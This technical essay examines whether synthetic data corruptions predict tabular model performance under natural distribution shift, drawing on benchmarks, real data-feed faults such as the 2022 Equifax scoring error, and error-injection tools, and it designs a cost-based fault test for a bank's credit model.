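Random drop, column drop, noise, unit errors and category swaps have something in common. What happens to a row depends only on the row's own values and on chance. Each damaged row keeps its label, so the share of defaults in the test set stays exactly the same. The rule that links true inputs to outcomes, $P(y \mid x)$, doesn't change either. If $\tilde{x}$ is the corrupted row, then

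$$P(y \mid \tilde{x}) = \sum_x P(y \mid x)\,P(x \mid \tilde{x})$$

The best prediction for a corrupted row is an average of the best predictions for all the rows it could have come from, weighted by how likely each is to be the original.

Suppose a bank knows only whether an applicant's credit history is long or short. A tester replaces 20% of the values with marginal draws. The table compares the resulting default rates with those in an imagined recession:

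| Recorded history | Share of applicants | Default rate, original | Default rate, corrupted | Default rate, recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 60% | 5% | 6.6% | 10% |
| Short | 40% | 25% | 22.6% | 40% |
| All | 100% | 13% | 13% | 22% |

After the corruption, 92% of the applicants with a recorded long history really have one, so the rate for that group is 0.92 × 5% + 0.08 × 25% = 6.6%. The groups are more alike because each now contains some members of the other.

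Random drop and noise cannot move the overall default rate from 13% or push any group's rate outside the original range of 5 to 25%. The recession does both, so no setting of either corruption can imitate it.

Within that range, a corruption can still reverse the relationship the model learned. If a supplier swaps the codes for "long" and "short", the applicants with a recorded long history default at 25% and the others at 5%.

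Corruptions can produce concept shift as well as covariate shift. In the corrupted column of the table, recorded histories still split 60 to 40 and only the outcome rates differ. In terms of the model's inputs, this is a pure concept shift, but it only blends existing groups. How much the limits matter depends on what natural shifts consist of.

### What natural shifts in tables consist of

The three datasets in the AdapTable experiment come from TableShift, a benchmark of 15 binary classification tasks. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) introduced the benchmark and tested 19 methods on it, comparing accuracy on unseen rows from each task's training population with accuracy on rows from a different population. The gap for well-tuned boosted trees ranged from 1.3 percentage points, for predicting income in a new region, to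 34.5, for predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer a question correctly.

The gap had a correlation of 0.71 with the change in label frequencies, and the four tasks with the largest label shift have the four largest gaps. But the label shift on a given task is the same for all 19 methods, so the correlation is based on at most 15 independent cases. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt also chose only tasks with a clear gap, so the benchmark can't be used to estimate how often natural shifts hurt performance.

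A change in label frequencies can lower a model's overall accuracy even if its accuracy on each class stays the same. Suppose the bank's model correctly classifies 95% of the people who repay and 30% of those who default. Its overall accuracy is 86.6% when 13% of people default and 80.7% when 22% do. A corruption test that keeps the labels fixed does not measure this loss of 5.9 points.

The second benchmark, WhyShift, separates covariate shift from concept shift. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used five datasets, mostly on census records and traffic, and 22 methods. Their measure comes from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) and relies on the kinds of people found in both populations. Let *P* be the old population, *Q* the new one and *S* a distribution over the inputs they share. Let $R_P(x)$ and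 $R_Q(x)$ be the model's expected error on input *x* under the old and the new rule. The total loss then splits into three steps:

$$E_Q[R_Q]-E_P[R_P] = \underbrace{E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]}_{\text{covariate}} + \underbrace{E_S[R_Q]-E_S[R_P]}_{\text{concept}} + \underbrace{E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{covariate}}$$

Suppose a model's error is 10% in the old population, 12% on the shared inputs under the old rule, 20% on the same inputs under the new rule, and 21% in the new population. Error rises by 11 points in total, and 8 of those points come from concept shift.

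Liu and colleagues report these results for seven shifts. The last column shows how well a straight line predicts accuracy in the new population from accuracy in the old one:

| Task and shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
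| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people (constructed by resampling) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The paper also covers 169 pairs of populations from different places in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Concept shift was the main cause in 80% of these pairs according to the paper's introduction, and in 87% according to its results section. The one shift over time in the table was mostly covariate shift, and that result may matter more to a bank that stays in one region.

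Wang, Liu and colleagues expanded the work to 8 datasets and 45 methods in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, last revised in 2025. They again found that concept shift was the most common kind, and that methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

The two benchmarks seem to disagree. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt found no clear link between the gap and their measure of concept shift, and they tentatively attribute the part of the gap that label shift doesn't explain to covariate shift. But they count any change in the frequency of outcomes as label shift. The default rate can rise because the mix of applicants has changed or because similar applicants now default more often. The second is a concept shift, so concept shift can cause label shift. The recession in the earlier table is an example of both.

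TableShift and WhyShift also differ on how well clean accuracy predicts accuracy after a shift. In TableShift, accuracy in the old and the new population had a correlation of 0.81, while most of the R² values in the WhyShift table are low. TableShift's figure pools all 15 tasks, and some tasks are easier than others in both populations, which can raise the correlation. WhyShift compares models on a single shift, which is closer to the choice a bank faces. Its results suggest that a bank can't safely choose a model for a new country by its clean score or its corruption score.

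Liu and colleagues suspect that concept shift is common in tables because important columns are missing. Two people with the same job and education may earn different amounts in California and Puerto Rico because of local economic conditions that the table doesn't record. A photograph usually contains most of what a person needs to label it, so the rule linking images to labels changes less.

### Splitting by time

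Many shifts are more gradual than a move to another region. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks and excluded those with data leaks or other defects. Of the rest, 53 might have drifted over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to test for it.

Rubachev and colleagues built a benchmark of eight industrial datasets with 98 to 1,026 columns each, including data on loan defaults, delivery times and house prices. The test rows always come from a later period than the training rows. They found that splitting the data by time instead of at random changes how methods rank and reduces XGBoost's lead. Boosted trees and simple neural networks with a special encoding for numbers did best overall, while many of the more complex networks lost the advantage they had shown on older benchmarks.

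A random split lets a model train on rows recorded later than the ones it must predict, and some methods may benefit from this more than others. Most corruption tests start from a random split. If the ranking of methods on intact rows depends on the split, their ranking on corrupted rows from a random split may not hold on next year's data.

*Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023) shows that simulated data can also understate the effect of a shift. Models predicted a cargo ship's power use, and the shifted data came from a later period and different wind speeds. Under the shift, average error rose by 6.6% on simulated ship data, from 875 to 933 kilowatts, and by 58.3% on real ship data, from 996 to 1,577. A designer who relied on the simulation would have expected about a ninth of the true percentage increase, although this was not a test of corruptions.

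### Tests that escape the limits

The argument from fixed labels applies only to tests that keep every row and corrupt the rows without regard to the outcome. A tester can also remove some rows or make the corruption depend on the outcome.

Resampling rows by their inputs, as two of the AdapTable operations do, can change the default rate but covers only covariate shift. A tester can also resample rows by outcome. In the example with long and short histories, drawing defaulters more often until they make up 22% of the rows raises the default rate to 9.0% for long histories and 38.6% for short ones, close to the imagined recession's 10% and 40%. This imitates the recession much better than any corruption of the cells could, but only because the recession raised both groups' risk in a similar way.

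A tester can imitate some other concept shifts by dropping a column and resampling the rows according to its values. Suppose half of the applicants with short histories work in a declining industry and default at 40%, while the other half default at 10%. Without the industry column, the correct estimate for a short history is 25%. If the tester resamples the rows so that 80% of these applicants work in the declining industry, the correct estimate rises to 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%. The default rate given the model's remaining columns has changed, even though the rate given all the columns is the same.

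This works with any column that the bank records but its model doesn't use, so the bank doesn't have to retrain anything. But the tester has to guess which hidden cause will change, and can only use recorded causes. Plain column drop has no resampling step, so it removes information without changing the default rate.

Real missing values can break the limits too. A doctor who orders no blood test because a patient looks well is using information that isn't in the table, so whether the value is missing depends on the outcome even after accounting for the whole row. A tester can imitate this by making the chance of removing a value depend on the label. If half of the defaulters and a tenth of the other applicants lose their credit history, the default rate among applicants with a missing history is 43%, far above the original maximum of 25%. If histories were removed at random, that rate would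 be 13%.

### Foundation models and company data

The evidence on tabular foundation models under natural shift is still thin. It includes Prior Labs' own benchmark results, Lee and colleagues' work on label shift, and *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024), which introduces a version of TabPFN for tables that change over time.

*Exploring Differences Between Tabular Enterprise Data and Public Benchmarks* (Kim, Schambach and colleagues, 2026) compared 557 prediction tasks from the business data of customers of the software company SAP with 260 public tasks. The SAP tasks had more text and codes, more repetition, more classes and less balanced outcomes. TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2, which do very well on the public tasks, did worse than an untuned random forest on the SAP tasks. ConTextTab, an SAP foundation model that reads text directly, did well on the SAP tasks but was slightly behind on the public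 ones.

This is strong evidence that rankings depend on the type of table, but weaker evidence about shift. Unless a benchmark defined its own split, the researchers divided the rows at random, so training and test rows came from the same population. The choice of tasks may also have affected the ranking, because the researchers kept only those on which a basic model clearly beat a naive guess. If that model was tree-based, the filter would have favoured random forests.

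The paper also reports more covariate drift in company data, but its measure is crude. The researchers compress the training and test rows and calculate the average number of bits per cell in each. Drift is the fractional fall in this number from training to test, and a rise counts as no drift. A fall from 20 bits to 18 gives a drift of 0.1, which is close to the top category, while a rise from 18 to 20 gives zero. Two sets of rows with entirely different values also show no drift if they compress equally well.

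The paper also notes that in company tables, a missing value may appear as "00000000" or as an empty string, and one column of quantities may mix pieces, tons and hours. A test that inserts clean missing-value markers or multiplies a whole column by 1,000 would not reproduce either problem.

### Faults and changed populations

A defender of corruption tests can reply that they are meant to simulate faults, not to predict how a model will perform in a recession. When the credit bureau's file format changes overnight, the next morning's applicants are the same kind of people as the day before and will repay at the same rate, so the test should keep the labels fixed. The results for images fit this reply, since synthetic blur predicted performance on real blur but corruption robustness did not carry over to photos of French shops.

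The reply holds for most faults in individual cells but is weaker for faults that remove whole rows. If the bank's software rejects every application without a credit history, young applicants disappear from the data and the population changes after all. The reply also doesn't justify presenting corruption results as evidence of robustness to distribution shift in general. Researchers who make that claim need to show that corruption scores agree with scores under real shifts on actual tables.

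### How to compare the two on tables

Comparing existing studies gives only weak evidence about whether corruption scores predict performance under real shifts. In TabFSBench, XGBoost and LightGBM were among the models whose performance fell most when columns were removed. In TableShift, no method consistently beat XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost under natural shift. This suggests that the two kinds of test can favour different models, but the benchmarks use different datasets, and TabFSBench filled the missing columns with the mean. AdapTable corrupted rows that had already shifted naturally, so its experiment cannot show whether performance under corruption predicts performance under natural shift.

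A direct test would adapt the design of Taori and colleagues. For each dataset, researchers would train the models once and score them on three sets of rows: intact rows held out from the training population, corrupted copies of those rows, and intact rows from a new population. The tasks in TableShift, WhyShift and TabReD could supply the populations. The main result would be the rank correlation between scores on the corrupted rows and scores on the new population, after adjusting both for clean accuracy.

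A rank correlation between corruption scores and performance under real shifts is unreliable with only a few models. If the two are unrelated, the correlation still varies by chance with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ for *n* models, which is 0.33 for 10 models and 0.14 for 50. With 10 models, even a correlation of 0.6 could be luck. Fifty settings of XGBoost would not count as 50 models, because they are likely to fail in similar ways. The comparison should include boosted trees, plain networks and foundation models, and it should report the correlation within each family and across all of them. Otherwise, a single difference between trees and networks could produce the whole result.

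Researchers should calculate the correlation between corruption scores and performance under real shifts separately for each dataset, since pooling easy and hard tasks would inflate it. They should also report the area under the ROC curve as well as accuracy. A change in label frequencies alone leaves the area the same but can lower accuracy considerably, so a corruption score might predict one but not the other.

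Column drop changes a model's inputs but leaves the labels fixed, so its scores should best predict performance under natural shifts that make a column less informative, such as when a new region records it carelessly. They should predict performance worst when the same applicants become riskier, since that changes the labels. If the scores predicted performance equally well under both kinds of shift, the likely explanation would be some general quality of the models that clean accuracy doesn't capture. The corruption test would then be useful for reasons that have little to do with the faults it simulates.

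## Testing one deployed model against the faults it is likely to meet

A bank with one model in use needs to know what that model will do when the bank's own data feeds fail. This is a narrower question than whether corruption scores predict performance in general. Documented failures show which faults to test.

### Documented faults and the operations that match them

In spring 2022, the credit bureau Equifax sent lenders wrong credit scores for about three weeks. Equifax (2022) blamed a coding issue on an old server. A settlement document from the Pennsylvania Attorney General (2024) traces the errors to a code change on March 17, after which some scoring models calculated date-based attributes from a fixed date instead of the current one. Equifax began investigating on March 22 and fully resolved the issue on April 8. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, found that Equifax had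 put "test code" into its live scoring system (*Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*). Its consent order (CFPB, 2025) adds that lenders received inaccurate credit attributes as well as scores, so a lender's own model could have received wrong values in several columns at once.

Equifax reported that most scores did not change and that fewer than 300,000 consumers had a shift of 25 points or more. The mortgage company Freddie Mac told its clients that about 12% of the scores released in the period may have been incorrect (KSL NewsRadio, *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers*). In August 2026, Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action over the error (Rough Draft Atlanta, 2026).

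The closest synthetic operation is AddDelta in tab_err, which adds the same amount to every value in a column. If the fixed date was a year in the past, a credit history of 96 months would become 84, and an account opened last month would have an age of −11 months. But AddDelta does not fit columns that count recent events. The number of loan applications in the past six months would become the number made between 12 and 18 months ago, and adding a constant cannot reproduce that change. A tester would have to rerun the code that calculates these columns, using the wrong date.

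In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues studied a hospital that changed its record system in 2008. The new system stored measurements under new codes, so columns built from the old codes became empty. A random forest trained on earlier years became much worse at predicting deaths, and its AUC fell by 0.29. When the researchers first merged codes with the same clinical meaning, the AUC fell by only 0.06.

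*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019), which describes Google's data checks, includes an example in which a code change sets a column to −1 for some rows. The model keeps making predictions, but they are less accurate for those rows, and the wrong values later enter the training data.

Schelter and colleagues describe two more cases they came across. In one, an engineer replaced missing ages with zero, and the model treated those people as toddlers. In the other, a company prepared its training data and its serving data in different cloud environments, and the two versions of the code gradually diverged.

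| Fault | Closest synthetic operation | What the operation leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date at Equifax | Add a constant to all date-based columns | Counts of recent events |
| New hospital record system | Drop all columns built from old codes together | The same measurements arrive under codes the model does not know |
| Column set to −1 at Google | Replace values with −1 in one part of the data | The false values later enter the training data |
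| Missing ages set to zero | Remove ages and fill them with zero | Very little |
| Diverging code | None | The tester has to run both versions on the same raw rows and compare the results |

The faults at Equifax, the hospital and Google affected whole columns or an identifiable set of rows. Random drop does not reproduce either pattern, and dropping columns independently would rarely remove the right combination of columns.

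### Tools for building realistic faults

*A Catalog of Data Errors* can serve as a checklist. It sorts 35 types of error into missing, incorrect and redundant data, and notes whether each is detectable in a single value, a row, a column or only at a higher level. Column drop produces what it calls an "empty attribute". Its "disguised missing value" covers the −1 at Google and made-up entries that pass format checks, such as a tax number of 12 345 678 901. An operator can cross off some types quickly. For instance, duplicate rows do not change the output of a model that predicts each row separately.

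Jenga, the library by Schelter and colleagues, adds a test of the checks that are supposed to stop bad data. Many companies compare serving data with a schema, a list of rules such as "this column must be complete". Schelter and colleagues generated a schema for video game reviews, adjusted it by hand, and applied 250 random corruptions to the test rows. They counted a corruption as harmful if the model's AUC fell by more than 3%:

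| | Schema raised an alarm | Schema raised no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful corruption | 88 | 48 |
| Harmless corruption | 39 | 75 |

The schema missed 35% of the harmful corruptions, and 31% of its alarms were for harmless ones. For example, it missed wrongly scaled star ratings because it had no rule for their range. These percentages depend on the mix of corruptions, which was random, so they do not predict how often the schema would fail in use. The individual misses are more useful because each one shows which rule to add.

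The operator also has to decide which cells to damage. tab_err takes the positions of the errors as a separate input, so the bank can mark all applications from one branch on one day and then apply several kinds of error to the same cells. tab_err can also rearrange the parts of an address and store a column as the wrong data type.

Past faults can show whether errors depended on the data. MechDetect (Jung, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier to predict which cells of a column contain errors. If the classifier does no better than one trained on shuffled error positions, MechDetect classifies the errors as completely random. Otherwise, it trains another classifier without the column's own values. If this classifier does worse than the first, the errors appear to depend on those values, and if it does equally well, they appear to depend on other columns.

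On 101 datasets with artificial gaps, MechDetect identified the mechanism correctly 89% of the time, but it had access to the missing values, which an operator usually lacks. Without them, its median accuracy on completely random gaps was about zero, because the classifier could read the position of each gap directly from the table. Chandler and colleagues tested it on wrong values instead of missing ones. It was right in at least 93% of cases when the errors were random or depended on another column, but in only 71 to 73% when they depended on the column itself. Because it needs the true values, it is most useful after a repair, for example when a supplier has resent a damaged file and the bank holds both versions. Adding the time of arrival as a column would also let it detect errors confined to certain hours.

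A tester can have a language model imitate real errors instead of writing rules to generate them. In *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) created TableEG by fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 12 tables with known errors. TableEG may replace the film title "Forrest Gump" with the title of another real film, whereas an older rule-based generator turns it into "Forrest GumX".

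TableEG averaged 78% on a score for similarity to real errors, compared with 49% for the rule-based generator. The score relies on TableEG's own internal representation of the text, which may favour it. A separate measure compares how errors are spread over columns. TableEG scored 82 out of 100 on this measure for a table of flights, and the rule-based generator scored 35, but TableEG was trained on other rows of that table. The researchers ran error detectors on the generated errors but did not test prediction models. TableEG changes one cell at a time, so it is better suited to simulating clerical mistakes than a failed data feed.

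### Searching for the most damaging pattern

All these tools require somebody to think of the fault or to have seen something like it. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Savage, which searches for damaging faults automatically. The user chooses a type of error, such as missing values, and a limit on the share of rows it may affect. Savage then looks for the group of rows in which such errors do the most harm.

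Savage describes each group by a pattern of value ranges, such as "under 30 and self-employed". It starts with patterns that use a single column. For each, an optimiser tries different ranges and error probabilities, retrains the model on the corrupted data each time, and measures performance on clean test rows. Savage keeps the most damaging patterns, adds one more column to each, and repeats the search until the damage stops growing or the patterns reach a maximum length. Because the patterns are readable, the user can reject any that seem unrealistic and run the search again.

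Zhu and colleagues compared Savage with random corruption on the Adult income table, using an automatic cleaning method to handle the missing values. The random figures are the worst of 100 attempts:

| Model | Corruption | AUC, 10% of rows | AUC, 30% | AUC, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Random | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | Savage | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Neural network | Random | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
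| Neural network | Savage | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Randomly placed missing values did no more harm in half the rows than in a tenth of them. But deliberately placed missing values in a tenth of the rows removed most of logistic regression's advantage over guessing. When Savage placed missing values in 30% or more of the rows, both models ranked people worse than chance.

Savage also did more harm than patterns designed by people. On a diabetes table, the F1 score was 0.95 with clean data. With errors in 30% of rows, it fell to 0.87 under a hand-made pattern from an earlier benchmark and to 0.36 under Savage's pattern. Savage removed values from the rows of people who had diabetes, no family history of it and at most two pregnancies, whereas the hand-made pattern did not use the diagnosis.

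These results don't carry over directly to a deployed model, because Savage corrupted the training rows. If values are missing mainly for people with one outcome, a model trained on those rows learns a false link between missing values and that outcome. A deployed model is already trained, so it cannot learn such a link from the data it receives in use.

The bank could still run the same search on past applications while keeping its model fixed, which would be faster because the model needs no retraining. The search should let the corruption depend on the outcome only where that is plausible, such as when applicants in trouble hide their debts. The bank should also measure the damage on rows it did not use in the search. Savage chooses its patterns by their effect on the same test rows it uses to report results, which can exaggerate the harm, though hardly enough to explain a fall from 0.85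 to 0.58.

How often harmful patterns occur is a separate question. Zhu and colleagues examined more than 1,100 incomplete columns in 398 public census tables. In 91% of the columns, a model could predict which values were missing from the other columns, with an F1 score above 0.9. This suggests that real gaps are mostly systematic. But if the score refers to the missing class, a model that always predicts "missing" also scores above 0.9 when at least 82% of a column is empty. The 91% figure would be more convincing if it were reported with the share of missing values.

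### A test for a credit model with 20 columns

A tester should begin by identifying the source of each column. Suppose the bank's model uses 20 columns: six from the credit bureau, eight from the application form, three from the bank's own accounts and three from an identity-checking service.

The next step is to group columns that fail together. Columns from one supplier usually form a group, but shared code can create others. If one function calculates all ages and durations, a wrong date would affect columns from several suppliers. A fault like the one at Equifax could do the same. A column may therefore belong to more than one group.

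Fault rates should come from the bank's logs and be measured as the share of days or applications affected, because counting incidents would give a three-week fault the same weight as a one-hour outage. If the bureau's feed fails on about seven days a year, for example, its fault rate is 2% of days. A log with no failures in three years is still consistent, at the 95% level, with a rate of up to about 3/1,095, or one day a year, assuming that days are independent.

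The tester then inserts the fault into the raw data and runs the bank's real preprocessing and validation code, followed by the model. The fault causes a delay and extra work if the code stops the applications and sends them to staff, but it causes wrong decisions if the code fills the empty columns and continues. A test that changes the table after preprocessing cannot show which of these would happen.

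The bank also needs a measure of loss that reflects its decisions. Suppose each loan to someone who defaults costs €5,000, and each refusal of someone who would have repaid costs €500. Among 1,000 applicants, 130 would default:

| Situation | Defaulters approved | Good applicants refused | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All columns present | 40 | 80 | 88% | €240,000 |
| All six bureau columns empty | 90 | 60 | 85% | €480,000 |
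| Everyone approved | 130 | 0 | 87% | €650,000 |

Losing the bureau data lowers accuracy by only three percentage points but doubles the cost. Approving everyone would be more accurate than using the model without that data, but far more expensive.

Next, suppose the six columns partly duplicate one another, so that losing one or two does little harm:

| Bureau columns lost | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
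|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost per 1,000 applications (€) | 0 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 35,000 | 70,000 | 130,000 | 240,000 |

The bank can now compare independent column drop with a loss of the whole feed, using the same 2% failure rate for each column. Under independent drop, the chance of losing exactly *k* of the six columns is

$$P(k) = \binom{6}{k}\, 0.02^k\, 0.98^{6-k}$$

This gives a probability of 10.8% that one column fails and 0.55% that two do. Multiplying each probability by its cost and adding the results gives an average extra cost of about €630 per 1,000 applications. If the feed fails as a whole, the average is 0.02 × €240,000 = €4,800, more than seven times as much.

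Raising the drop rate to the usual 20% doesn't solve the problem, because all six bureau columns would still disappear together in only one draw out of 15,625. Draws that remove those six and leave the other 14 columns intact would be rarer still, at about one in 355,000. A tester who wants to know what happens when the bureau fails should just remove those six columns.

Independent drop can also overstate the cost. If the model needed all six columns, so that losing any one cost the full €240,000, independent drop would give an average of about €27,400, because it damages at least one column in 11.4% of draws. The averages agree only when the cost of losing several columns equals the sum of the costs of losing each one alone.

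The report should give the result for the worst column group as well as the average. An average extra cost of €4,800 adds only 2% to the normal cost, but it hides the seven days a year on which the cost doubles. The bank should also break down the results by type of applicant. If 18 of the 50 additional loans to defaulters go to the 150 self-employed applicants, that is 12 for every 100 self-employed applicants, compared with about 4 for every 100 others.

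### Estimating accuracy before the outcomes are known

Corrupted data can also help the bank estimate its model's accuracy before it knows who defaulted. Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann (2020) proposed a method for this in *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Classifiers on Unseen Data*. They take labelled rows that the model has not trained on and apply many corruptions of different types and strengths. For each corrupted batch, they record the distribution of the model's predicted probabilities and its true accuracy. They then train a second model to predict accuracy from these distributions.

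When a new batch arrives without labels, the second model estimates the deployed model's accuracy and can raise an alarm if the estimate is too low. For example, if most applicants suddenly receive a default probability near 13%, the deployed model may have lost the columns that let it distinguish between them. Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann found that the estimates were reliable in most cases, and better than those of several other methods even for errors the researchers had not specified in advance.

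The method can detect only problems that change the distribution of the model's outputs. If similar applicants begin to default more often, their predicted probabilities stay the same and so does the estimated accuracy. The bank should also train the second model on the loss of whole column groups from its own data, because scattered gaps alone include no examples of a lost supplier.

### Cleaning rows before the model uses them

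An operator can also try to repair suspicious values. In *From Data Imputation to Data Cleaning*, Jäger and Bießmann (2024) train a model for each column that predicts its value from the rest of the row. They use conformal prediction to turn each prediction into a range or set of plausible values, and if the recorded value lies outside it, they replace that value with the best prediction.

One study tested a data-cleaning method based on conformal prediction. It used 16 datasets and four types of error: values swapped between columns, wrong scaling, Gaussian noise and shifted category frequencies. Each error affected 1, 5, 10, 30 or 50% of the values, for a total of 320 experiments, and only the test data contained errors. The method led to better predictions than a similar one without conformal prediction in about 61% of experiments. With a strict setting, it led to better predictions than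 no cleaning in about 60% of cases.

The setting is a confidence level, and the method changes values more readily when it is lower. If all cells are correct and come from the same distribution as the training data, a level of 0.999 wrongly flags at most about 0.1% of them. In a table with 20 columns, if these mistakes are independent, about 2% of correct rows would contain a false alarm. At a level of 0.8, about 99% could. These false alarms help to explain the results on the hardest fifth of the experiments, where the sets of plausible values were largest. Cleaning helped in about 71% of these experiments at a level of 0.999 but in only 18% at 0.8, and the losses were often tens of percent.

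Chandler and colleagues later found modest benefits in tests at the strict level. The median improvement in the prediction score was 0.7% for completely random errors and 3.5% for errors that depended on another column.

This kind of cleaning is least promising when a supplier fails, because it repairs each bureau column partly from the other five, which are also wrong. It may also replace a correct but unusual income with a typical one, so the bank should measure its effect on intact applications before switching it on.

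### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. It also requires supporting technical and organisational measures, which may include backups and fail-safe plans. Most systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The article does not prescribe a corruption test or set an acceptable loss in performance, so a bank has to justify its own choices. The duties for high-risk systems now begin in December 2027 at the earliest, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

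### What a passed test allows an operator to claim

A model can pass a test only if the operator sets a limit beforehand. Suppose the bank decides that losing the bureau's feed may add at most €300,000 in costs per 1,000 applications, and it runs the test on 10,000 past applications. In line with the earlier figures, the model approves 500 more defaulters and refuses 200 fewer good applicants, and no other decisions change. The average extra cost is €240,000 per 1,000 applications, with a 95% confidence interval from about €219,000 to €261,000, so the model passes.

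The bank can then claim that the extra cost of losing these six columns stays below the bank's limit, for this version of its model and software and for applicants like those in the test. The result doesn't show that the model is robust to data errors in general. A fault that fills the same columns with another applicant's values might cost much more, and a natural shift could change the default rate.

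The phrase "applicants like those in the test" also excludes people whom the bank would previously have refused, because the bank knows the outcomes only of applicants to whom it lent money. If the missing columns lead the model to approve such people, the past data don't show whether they would have repaid, so the true cost could exceed the limit even though the model passed. The bank could reduce this uncertainty by sending applications to staff whenever the bureau's feed fails, and by repeating the test after any change to the model, its software or its suppliers.
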